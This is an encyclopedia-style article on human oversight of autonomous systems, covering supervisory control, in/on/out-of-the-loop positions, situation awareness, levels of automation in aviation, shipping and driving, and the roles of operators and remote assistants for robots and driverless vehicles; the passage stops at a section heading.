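# Human oversight of autonomous and intelligent systems: operator roles and trust

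## What it means to oversee an autonomous system

A person who oversees an autonomous system monitors what a machine or program does on its own and has the knowledge, authority and means to correct or stop it. A ship's officer does this while the autopilot steers, and so does a technician who looks after warehouse robots. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such jobs since the 1960s, first in spaceflight, aviation and power plants. Lawmakers took up the subject later, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems.

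The vocabulary of oversight is older than most of the machines it describes, and different fields use the same words differently. People who disagree about whether someone "is in control" of a vehicle or a ship often mean different things by the phrase.

### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine carries out functions that somebody fixed beforehand, whereas an autonomous machine chooses its own actions, within stated conditions, without a person taking part in the choice.

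A lift is a simple example of automation. The passenger presses 5, the cab goes to the fifth floor, and the doors open. A ship's autopilot has a little more latitude. The officer sets a heading, and the autopilot moves the rudder as much as the wind and waves require. Nobody chooses those rudder angles in advance, but a basic autopilot will hold its heading even when another ship is in the way. In a driverless taxi, the passenger gives only a destination. The vehicle selects the route, the lane, the speed and the gap to the car in front, and it has to predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross.

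No sharp line runs between these machines. A lift in a tall building selects which of several calls to answer first, which is a choice of a sort, and the taxi chooses within objectives and limits that its engineers gave it. What grows from the lift to the taxi is the range of possible actions and the variety of situations, so the designers can settle less and less in advance. (Researchers have tried to grade this growth in scales called levels of automation.)

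The difficulty of defining autonomy shows in official documents. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code that the organisation invited governments to apply from 1 July 2026, reserves the word "autonomous" for processes or equipment that "under specified conditions, determine control action(s) without human intervention". Read literally, this definition covers a conventional autopilot and probably a lift. The preamble adds that better automation alone does not make a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). The ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew on board would otherwise perform. The boundary therefore depends on whose work the technology takes over, and hardly at all on how sophisticated it is. *Ergonomics of human-system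 interaction* (2022), CEN's republication of ISO/TR 9241-810, a technical report on robotic, intelligent and autonomous (RIA) systems, leaves existing definitions aside because its drafters found so little agreement on terms.

### The control loop and the supervisor

All these machines depend on control loops. The autopilot reads the compass, compares the reading with the heading the officer set, moves the rudder to reduce the difference, and reads the compass again. Engineers call the loop closed because each action affects the next measurement. When a helmsman steers by hand, he completes the same loop by reading the compass and turning the wheel.

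Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used two loops to describe how a person controls a process through a computer in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). In the lower loop, a computer reads the sensors and drives the machinery. In the upper loop, a person gives commands to a computer and reads its displays. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the person sets goals and conditions, receives information and makes adjustments from time to time, while the computer runs the lower loop by itself. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, whose staff turn general directives into detailed work and send back a summary.

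The analogy also exposes a weakness, because such a supervisor can see and act on the process only through the computer. Sheridan's diagram includes a gap between the computer that serves the person and the computers that run the tasks. In practice, this gap may be a transmission delay or a low-bandwidth communications link. If the summary arrives late or contains errors, the supervisor's picture of the process will be outdated or wrong.

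Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes each. A warehouse robot that carries shelves to packing tables, with one technician supervising it, can illustrate them.

To plan, the technician finds out what the robot can lift and where it tends to get stuck, then decides which orders come first, which aisles stay closed to it and how fast it may go near people. Teaching, or programming, means putting that plan into a form the robot's software can use: a map with the closed aisles marked, a speed limit and a list of priorities. Once the robot sets off, the technician monitors it by comparing its position and progress on a screen with the plan. When the robot halts in front of a loose sheet of plastic wrap, the technician intervenes, either by sending a new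 route, which is a return to teaching, or by steering it out by hand, which is direct control. The technician learns by going through the log after the shift. In this case, the technician finds eleven stops at hanging wrap and has somebody tidy that aisle before the next day's run.

The functions feed back into each other at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring take seconds. Returning from intervening to teaching may take minutes, and a lesson from the log can be included in the plan the next day at the earliest.

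The number of activities is not fixed at five. Sheridan listed six in the 1984 paper, where discovering that the machine has failed or finished is a separate activity, and another text of his, on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), has diagnosis as the extra one. Park and colleagues identified seven stages after watching 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents and having them draw their own workflows. Two of those stages, waiting and reviewing, have no entry of their own in Sheridan's list. A developer who hands over a task and comes back to inspect the result is supervising, but does much less watching than the operators Sheridan had in mind.

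Monitoring is the oversight function that people find hardest to keep up. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the familiar reasons that attention drifts and anomalies stop looking odd, and add a structural one: the more closely a person checks each action, the less they gain by delegating. In their example, a software agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each reply, she would be back to doing the work she had delegated. They therefore propose putting most of the effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, and writing down in advance when the agent must call on a person.

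This seems right for correspondence, but less so for a robot that is about to hit somebody's ladder, because a better plan for next week won't prevent the collision. Oversight then depends entirely on the conditions for calling a person, which work only if they trigger the call early enough for the person to act.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe a person's position as in, on or out of the loop. The terms differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

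A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval to act. They are on the loop if the system can act without approval but gives them a real chance to stop or change the action, and out of the loop if it acts without giving them that chance. For example, if a warehouse robot's software selects a route through a closed aisle, a technician in the loop must agree before the robot takes it. With a technician on the loop, the robot announces the route and takes it unless the technician cancels within ten seconds. With a technician out of the loop, the robot takes the route and the technician reads about it in the morning.

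*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) distinguishes systems by whether the human is in, on, or out of the loop. A system with a human in the loop takes no action without that person's approval, so it must run slowly enough for the person to evaluate each proposal. This arrangement suits separate decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. A system with the human out of the loop may have had some initial guidance but otherwise acts alone.

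Immanuel Barshi, writing about surprises from automation in aviation, uses the terms differently. For him, "in the loop" means controlling the machine directly, and "on the loop" means supervising the automation without direct control. The test still works, since nobody corrects the course if a pilot who is flying by hand does nothing. But an aircraft keeps flying when its pilot does nothing, whereas a robot that waits for approval stands still. So "in the loop" doesn't guarantee that doing nothing is safe, and readers have to find out whether the phrase refers to approving a machine's actions or controlling it directly.

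The test depends on what the system does, whatever its controls are labelled. If a screen shows an "approve" button but the system proceeds anyway when a timer runs out, the person is on the loop. The answer can also differ between functions of the same system. A taxi may wait for a remote employee's consent before it drives around a crash scene, but brake without waiting for anyone's consent.

### Oversight, monitoring, control and accountability

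*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people whose input a decision process needs from people who can correct it. An overseer can monitor the process and intervene in it, but the process does not need the overseer's input to reach decisions by default. A person who approves every decision without reading it is not overseeing anything, even though every decision goes through them. On this account, oversight is closest to being on the loop, but holding a particular position is not enough to make someone an overseer.

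*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight of a running system as monitoring together with intervention, though the overseer may delegate the intervention to someone else. A guard who watches a neighbouring company's warehouse robots on camera can monitor them but has no power over them. If the guard could phone a technician with a stop button, that would be some way towards oversight.

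In the narrow sense used here, control is continuous action on a process, such as a helmsman steering a ship. An overseer acts only occasionally, and not at all when all goes well. The International Maritime Organization uses the word more broadly, for any purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives, and counts even acquiring information as part of a "control action". In its code, "human oversight and control" covers the ability to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions, and intervene or override.

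Accountability is the duty to answer for what happened, and a person can have it without having been able to prevent anything. Under the maritime code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. This rule is meant to keep accountability and control together.

Accounts differ on how much blame should follow from the overseer's role. *Don't blame me* (2026) restates the usual account, in which people are morally responsible only if their actions led to the outcome (the causal condition) and they understood the situation well enough (the epistemic condition). In the study's drone scenario, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Baum and colleagues defend a stricter duty, under which whoever sets an agent's rules must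 answer for what it does regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That argument is much stronger for the person who configured the system than for an employee who was assigned to monitor it.

Suppose such an employee sits in a room with a button that stops the warehouse robot at once, but with no screen or window, and nobody calls. The employee is on the loop by the test of doing nothing, because the robot carries on unless the employee presses the button. Yet the employee is not monitoring the robot, since there is nothing to watch, and does not control it in the helmsman's sense.

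An employee who can stop a warehouse robot with a button, but cannot tell when it is dangerous, is not overseeing it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The employee has causal power, and we can assume the right temperament and intentions, but lacks epistemic access. Any press of the button is therefore a guess, as likely to interrupt a harmless trip as a dangerous one. Pressing it all the time would prevent collisions, but the robot could not do its job. If the robot injures somebody, the employer can point to the employee as the person in charge of the button, but the employee can fairly reply that they had no way to know when to press it.

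Moving the same button to a pillar beside the aisle would fix this, because a packer there could see the robot heading for a colleague and know when to press it. How much information is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues concede that "sufficient" access and power remain vague terms, so the same arrangement may be effective in one context and not in another.

### Situation awareness

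In the 1990s, the American engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account of what an operator needs to know. Her model divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements in the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The International Maritime Organization's definition uses the same sequence and adds the condition of the ship's own systems to what the operator must perceive.

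At the first level, for example, a person supervising a cargo ship from shore notices a radar echo two nautical miles ahead and a warning that one of the ship's cameras has failed. At the second, she understands that the echo is a fishing vessel with its nets out, that her ship has to keep clear of it, and that the collision-avoidance software has been relying on the failed camera. At the third, she works out that at present speeds the ships will meet in eight minutes and that the software may not turn in time.

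The levels build on each other but can fail separately. An operator may see every reading and still not know which mode the machine is in, or may understand the present state and fail to predict where it leads. Intervention usually depends on the third level, prediction, because an operator who acts only on what has already happened is often too late. An operator who trusts the machine to cope also has less reason to monitor it.

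Awareness also takes time to build. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues link awareness to the safe transfer of control. The maritime code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" before a person assumes responsibility, but it does not specify a number of minutes.

### The operational design domain and the fallback state

An overseer often has to anticipate whether the machine is about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions for which its designers built it. For a driverless taxi, these might be the mapped streets of one city, in any light but not in snow. For a ship's navigation software, they might include an area of sea, a maximum wind speed and a maximum wave height. The International Maritime Organization also includes the condition of the machine itself, so a failed component can take a system out of its domain even on a calm day. It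 also wants each system to be able to detect whether it is still within its domain. This ability is very important because an overseer cannot easily compensate for a machine that fails to detect that it has left.

The code uses a wider term, the operational envelope, for the ship as a whole. A ship can remain within its envelope even when one of its systems is outside its domain, as when fog blocks the cameras' view but the radar still works. Under the code, this is a degraded state, and the voyage may continue.

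If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as holding position or anchoring. The designers also have to work out how the ship enters that state, stays there safely and recovers from it. The ship should notify its operators of the change. If the fallback fails, contingency plans apply. Under the code, a ship is in an unsafe state if it is outside its envelope, its performance is failing and it has not reached a fallback state.

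A good fallback depends on where the machine is. A lift that loses power can clamp its brakes and wait. A taxi can usually pull over, though stopping on a level crossing would be worse than driving on. A ship drifts when its engines stop, so doing nothing is rarely safe at sea. The maritime code therefore allows for several fallback states and calls for evidence that each one avoids making matters worse. Location also matters for the button in the closed room. Even with a screen beside it, the person pressing it would need to know what the robot does once it has stopped and whether it is blocking the fire exit.

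## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Before a warehouse robot or a cargo ship goes into service, somebody has to decide which tasks to give its software and which to leave to people. Human factors researchers call this function allocation. It largely determines what an overseer can do later, because a technician whose job does not include approving routes probably won't see a bad one in time to object.

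### Fitts's list and the leftovers

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control that included a short list comparing people with the machines of the day. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list's eleven statements. People appeared to be better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, performing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computing), and doing many things at once.

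The obvious way to use the list is to give each task in a job to whichever side has the advantage. On a ship, for example, the autopilot holds the course and the officer judges whether a fishing boat is behaving oddly. The method is quick and often gives sensible results. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that it was still the most widely used technique, in its original form or a variant.

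Parts of the list are out of date. It assigns long-term storage to people, although databases now do that job. It also assigns inductive reasoning to people, but in 2011 de Winter and Dodou described machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his colleagues had warned in the report that they could not foresee what machines people would build. In 1962, Fitts wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

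He also saw a problem with the comparison itself. If psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine that performs it as well or better. A human advantage on the list may therefore show only that nobody yet understands the function well enough. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that describing people in terms that suit machines leads designers to remove people altogether, although he accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains and predicts what engineers automate. Engineers do tend to automate routine work first, which supports the theory. But a ship designer deciding what to automate needs more than a good prediction of what other designers will do.

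In practice, designers often follow a crude "leftover" rule, automating whatever they can at an acceptable cost and leaving the rest to people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who want to eliminate an unreliable operator still leave that operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate.

Leaving people whatever tasks the machine can't do works well enough for a lift, where they only have to press a button and occasionally call a technician. On a ship, the remaining tasks might be watching a screen for six hours, clearing ice off a camera, and taking over when the traffic becomes too complex for the software to handle. Nobody chose these tasks as a set that one person could do well. Fitts's report had already advised giving people active tasks and urged "great caution" in assuming that they could monitor complex machines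 and take over after a breakdown, since attention and skill fade with disuse.

### From ten levels to four stages

The 1951 report also sketched four arrangements for air traffic control, ranging from fully automatic control to control by people with good displays. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, divided the range much more finely. Their subject was underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance, but their ten levels of automation spread to many other fields. In the simplified wording that later became common, the levels are:

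1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
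8. The computer acts and informs the person if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of it from level 7. The steps differ in both size and kind. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, whereas levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. The step from 5 to 6 matters a great deal for oversight because the system needs the person's approval to act at level 5, but at level 6 it acts unless the person objects.

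The scale also leaves out the early stages of a task. A ship's software may only suggest a course, which puts it at level 4, yet supply all the information the officer uses to judge the suggestion. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) address this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by setting a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The ten levels describe the deciding stage, and the other stages each have their own range from low to high. Designers then judge a proposed allocation by its likely effects on the person's workload, situation awareness, skill and willingness to check the machine. They also consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

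Suppose a coastal cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots, at night. A ferry is 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, so 5 miles away, and is heading west at 9 knots. In twenty minutes, the ship will have moved 4 miles north and the ferry 3 miles west, which puts them in the same place. The ferry is crossing from starboard, so the collision regulations require the cargo ship to keep clear. Here are two ways to divide the work:

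| Stage | Software advises | Software acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software combines radar, cameras and other ships' position broadcasts | The same |
| Analysing it | Software calculates the closest approach and warns the officer | The same |
| Deciding | Software suggests turning 30° to starboard, and the officer chooses (level 4) | Software chooses the turn and allows two minutes for a veto (level 6) |
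| Acting | The officer sets the new heading | Software sets the new heading |
| What the officer has left to do | Look out, judge the suggestion, make the turn and check that it works | Look out, find any reason to veto within two minutes, and check that the turn works |

If the ship turned at once, the two vessels would pass about 1.6 nautical miles apart. Ignoring the time the ship needs to turn, each minute of delay reduces that distance by roughly 150 metres. With twelve minutes left, a two-minute veto period would reduce the passing distance from about 1,750 metres to 1,450, which is acceptable. With three minutes left, it would reduce the distance from about 440 metres to 150. A veto therefore suits this situation only if the software announces its decision early.

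If there is a small wooden fishing boat to starboard, with a weak radar echo and no position transmitter, an officer who is about to turn the ship has a good reason to look that way first. An officer with a veto has two minutes to discover the boat, while the display shows open water and so supports the software's choice. Both allocations automate the acquisition and analysis of information to the same degree, but they give the officer quite different jobs.

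### One number for a whole vehicle

SAE International, an engineering association, sets out a separate scale for road vehicles in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. Its six levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. At Level 0 the driver does all of it, even if the car brakes briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does the whole task within its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can also reach a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to respond. Level 5 extends this to all the roads and conditions a typical driver could manage.

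The April 2021 edition is still in force, but a revision is in progress. In September 2026, the British standards catalogue listed the equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. The German standards institute lists the ISO/SAE revision as a committee draft, with work starting in August 2023.

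In a scoping exercise finished in 2021, the International Maritime Organization used four degrees of autonomy to check which of its existing rules would fit autonomous ships. At degree one, the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board are ready to take control. At degree two, people control the ship from another location but seafarers remain on board, while at degree three nobody is on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

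These maritime degrees measure something different from SAE's levels, though the two scales look similar. SAE's levels depend on whether a person or the system drives, and which of them responds when the system cannot continue. The first three maritime degrees depend mostly on where the people are, so a ship can move from degree one to degree three without any added automation. A ship with nobody on board that is steered by hand from a distance is at degree three, whereas a car driven remotely with no automation engaged is at Level 0. Software that avoids collisions unaided could belong to degree one if an officer is on board ready to take over, and to degree four if nobody is on board.

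SAE assigns automation levels to the feature in use, though journalists often give a whole vehicle a single level. Božović (2026) does this for Waymo's driverless taxis in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, which is a fair shorthand for a taxi that only ever drives itself. A private car, however, may have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking, and its driver's duties change each time one of them switches on. A ship can also operate at more than one degree during a single voyage, for example if its crew take over near the harbour.

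A level also means very little without the operational design domain. SAE International gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather must handle much harder conditions. SAE therefore treats the levels as names for different arrangements, does not rank them by merit or sophistication, and rules out fractions such as 2.5.

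Manufacturers assign an SAE level according to the role they intend for the person, not how well anyone performs. Somebody who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the "fallback-ready user" in SAE's terms. This is a reasonable way to classify designs, since lawmakers could not use a category that changed whenever a driver fell asleep, but it is less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether anybody was ready to take over.

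### The objection that automation creates new work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods reject task allocation altogether in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title plays on an abbreviation of "men are better at, machines are better at". Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues make a related case in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), which counts among its myths the idea that machines can simply substitute for people.

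In real work, tasks depend on each other. Dividing a job by list or level ignores this by assuming that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. For example, an officer who plots nearby ships by hand learns their courses and also gets a feel for the traffic, which helps with the next decision. If software does the plotting, the officer has to get that feel in some other way.

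The handover also brings tasks that did not exist before. Somebody must set the software's limits, learn where it makes mistakes, compare what it shows with the view from the window, and work out what it will do next. These tasks call for different strengths from the old ones. In a later book, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, Dekker argues that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpectedly, rather than replacing a human weakness. So a designer cannot predict what the new job will be like by comparing people and machines at the old tasks. Dekker and Woods conclude that developers should stop asking "who does what" and work out how to make automation a good "team player".

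The argument is convincing except for its last step. The amount of new work varies a lot, and the lift again shows how small it can be. Even when there is a lot of new work, people may have less to do overall, or more interesting things to do. A collision-avoidance program, however cooperative, either has the authority to turn the ship or doesn't, so somebody still has to decide who does what. De Winter and Dodou also report a reply from Gavan Lintern, who thought that engineers could not take seriously a proposal to abandon that question.

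Parasuraman and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so they judge an allocation by its effects on the person. The objection is a much stronger argument against the leftover rule, under which nobody considers the resulting job.

### The case for keeping levels

Levels give engineers, lawyers and regulators a common language. Lawmakers deciding whether the person behind the wheel may read a book, for example, need the distinction between Level 2, where the driver must supervise, and Level 3, where the user need only respond to a request. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how a technical vocabulary grew to include the human roles. SAE has an interest in the standard's success, but the account is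 consistent with the 2021 edition, which devotes whole tables to what users do.

Levels may also help predict how people will perform. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The two allocations on the cargo ship differ in whether automation selects the action, so the result favours the advisory one when failures are likely or serious.

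It is less clear whether the predicted trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it in their own studies of professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator. In their reply to David Kaber's critique of the models, they agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms face. Their results do not rule out the trade-off at sea, but a designer who chooses a level of automation based on laboratory averages should test the choice with a real crew.

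### Adaptive allocation

A fixed allocation of tasks can become unsuitable when conditions change. A ship's officer may have time to judge every suggestion from the machine in open water, but far too little in a crowded strait. Under adaptive allocation, tasks move between person and machine during operation, depending on the person's workload or performance, or on events such as entering the strait. The idea arose partly from frustration with Fitts's list, since a task that either can do acceptably need not be assigned permanently to one of them.

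Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested one form of adaptive task allocation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a simplified flight simulation had to notice when an automatic system failed to deal with engine faults. The experimenters had some of them do the engine task by hand for a while, then automated it again. Those participants later detected more of the automation's failures. The experimenters planned this switch and tested it in a laboratory, so the result supports giving people regular turns at a task more than it supports having a computer reallocate tasks according to their measured workload.

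Such computers exist in research, but they are hard to get right. One group that de Winter and Dodou discuss calculated a driver's workload from age, speed and road curvature, and used the result to delay dashboard messages. De Winter and Dodou doubt that the calculation would hold up on a real road, where many other things influence a driver. A badly timed handover is also worse than a badly timed message. If software took over collision avoidance because the officer seemed busy, and the officer didn't notice, they might both turn the ship, or neither might turn it.

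A person and a machine can avoid such handovers by doing the task together. With shared control, for example, a driver feels the automation's steering as a gentle force on the wheel and can push against it, whereas with traded control they take turns steering. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the two approaches among themselves and conclude that they prefer traded control in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

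### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson and colleagues start from the substitution objection in *Coactive Design* (2014), and unlike Dekker and Woods they offer a procedure. The designer breaks a job into small steps and lists the capacities each requires. For every step, the designer records whether the person or the machine could perform it, how reliably, and whether the other could help. The entries show where the two will depend on each other. At those points, each needs to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct or influence it.

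Applying the method to the cargo ship identifies useful design features that choosing a level of automation would not. The software can perform the step "detect vessels to starboard", though not reliably for small wooden boats, and the officer can help by looking out of the window. The designers should therefore design the system to show the officer which areas the sensors cover poorly, announce the planned turn before the veto period starts, and let the officer mark a boat on the display so that the software recalculates. All three would be useful at level 4 or level 6.

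In an earlier experiment, Johnson and colleagues had people move coloured blocks in a simulation with a software partner. Giving the partner more autonomy reduced the person's burden but made the partner's behaviour harder to follow, and the most autonomous version did not produce the best teamwork. The method's best-known success came in 2013, when Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used it to prepare for a US defence agency's competition with simulated humanoid robots, and won. The team came second with a real robot in the 2015 finals. These results are impressive, but a competition has no control group, so nobody knows how the same engineers would have done without the method. The analysis is also laborious, and a designer has to repeat parts of it whenever the software's abilities change.

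## The roles that operators are given

People with very different jobs often share the title "operator". One operator may drive a stuck taxi with a joystick while the person in the next seat tells another taxi that the object in front of it is a paper bag. The joystick driver has to react within a second or so, but the colleague can usually take longer because the other taxi is standing still.

### Five roles around a robot

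Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology expanded three roles from earlier work on robots (supervisor, operator and peer) to five in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002). Scholtz made the mechanic a separate role from the operator, and the bystander a separate role from the peer.

Scholtz describes five roles that people can have with a robot. A supervisor monitors the robot and passes any intervention to the right person. An operator changes the settings of its control software, replaces one behaviour with another, or drives the robot from a distance. A mechanic adjusts physical parts such as a camera. A peer, or teammate, works alongside the robot and can adapt its actions to the situation but not change its plan. A bystander gives the robot no commands but shares its space, and so needs some idea of what it will do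 next.

Suppose a robot carries linen through a hospital. A porter who tells it to wait while he clears a doorway is a peer, but sending it to a different ward would change the plan, which is not a peer's job. A visitor who steps aside to let it pass is a bystander. Scholtz's supervisor has a narrower job than Sheridan's, who also intervenes personally. In a small control room, the same person will probably supervise and intervene.

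### Roles in the driver's seat

Road vehicles need finer distinctions, because a second's delay can matter. The 2021 edition of SAE International's *J3016* defines five categories of user: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant. The roles don't overlap, but one person can hold several of them in turn during a trip. SAE International issued a revised edition in September 2026, which rewords the short descriptions of the levels of driving automation.

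A supervising driver is a driver with a Level 1 or Level 2 feature switched on. SAE has no separate category for this person, but it defines supervising as monitoring the feature, responding when it acts inappropriately and doing the rest of the driving. If cruise control brings the car too close to the one in front on a bend, the driver has to notice and brake.

A fallback-ready user has a Level 3 feature switched on and must be qualified and able to drive. The user need not monitor the road but must be receptive, which SAE compares to being able to notice a fire alarm without having listened for it. The user must respond to requests to intervene and to obvious failures, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car sideways. Glass falling out of a side mirror doesn't count as obvious, because the user may not notice and the system can drive without the mirror glass. After a request, the system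 keeps driving for at least several seconds. The vehicle may have a last-resort function that stops it in its path if the user still doesn't respond, possibly in a lane full of traffic.

A safety driver sits in a vehicle whose automated system is still being tested and takes over before the system does harm. SAE's table of roles has no such category. It classes anyone inside a vehicle with a Level 4 system engaged as a passenger, even though a safety driver is employed to watch the road with their hands near the wheel. The work is much closer to a supervising driver's, but harder, because the prototype may need no help for hours and its developers may change the software between shifts.

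### Roles at a distance

A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time without sitting at the vehicle's own controls. SAE's definition includes someone who stands beside a car, or even sits in its back seat, and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself. BSI (2023), the British standards body, restricts the term to people beyond line of sight, but extends it to "monitoring the driving environment with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". A person who watches a driverless shuttle on a screen, ready to press the stop button, is therefore a remote driver under BSI's definition but probably not under SAE's, since the automated system does all the driving. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy, follows SAE and repeats that the remote driver has authority to overrule the automated system.

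A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle continues to do all the driving. SAE's simplest example is an object in the lane that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) likewise describes guidance without direct control. This help saves operators the cost and delay of sending somebody to free the vehicle, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. BSI also counts giving information to passengers and other road users as assistance.

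In SAE's usage, a dispatcher puts a vehicle into driverless service by checking that it is ready and switching on its automated system. The dispatcher may also send the vehicle to a customer, as a taxi dispatcher does. Choosing the destination and departure time is never remote assistance, even if the same employee does both jobs.

A job title doesn't reliably show which of these roles somebody has. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) found that researchers use "teleoperation", "remote support", "indirect control" and other terms with overlapping meanings. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) treats remote monitoring as a third type, alongside driving and assistance. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) instead includes monitoring in both of the other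 types, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for.

The following table compares the roles. The times are typical, and only the fallback-ready user's "several seconds" comes from SAE.

| Role | Who starts the exchange | What the person decides | Time available | Controls motion? | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of a robot | The supervisor, on noticing a problem | Whether to intervene, and whom to send | Until the problem does harm | No | The robot carries on |
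| Operator of a robot | The supervisor, or the robot's fault alert | Settings, behaviour or movements | Minutes for settings, about a second when driving | Only when driving it | The fault remains |
| Mechanic | The supervisor or operator | What to adjust or replace | Minutes to hours | No | The robot stays out of service |
| Peer | Either side | Small changes within the plan | Seconds | Indirectly | The robot follows its plan |
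| Bystander | Nobody, they simply meet | Where to walk | Seconds | No | The robot has to avoid the person |
| Supervising driver | The driver, without a prompt | When to correct the feature or switch it off | Often a second or two | Partly, and can take over fully | The feature carries on, though some cars brake to a stop |
| Fallback-ready user | The system, or an obvious failure | Whether to drive on or stop | At least several seconds after a request | After taking over | The vehicle may stop in its path |
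| Safety driver | The safety driver, without a prompt | When the prototype is about to make a mistake | Often a second or two | After taking over | The prototype carries on |
| Remote driver | The system, the driver or the trip plan | Steering, speed and responses to traffic | About a second, less any transmission delay | Yes | The vehicle needs its own means of stopping |
| Remote assistant | Usually the vehicle | An answer, a permission or a path | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | No | The vehicle waits or moves to a safe stop |
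| Dispatcher | The dispatcher | Whether the vehicle is ready, and when it leaves | Minutes, before the trip | No | The vehicle stays parked |

The safety driver and the remote assistant differ most in the last column. A prototype keeps moving when its safety driver looks away, whereas a vehicle waiting for a remote assistant's advice has already stopped, so it loses time if nobody answers.

### Where assistance ends and driving begins

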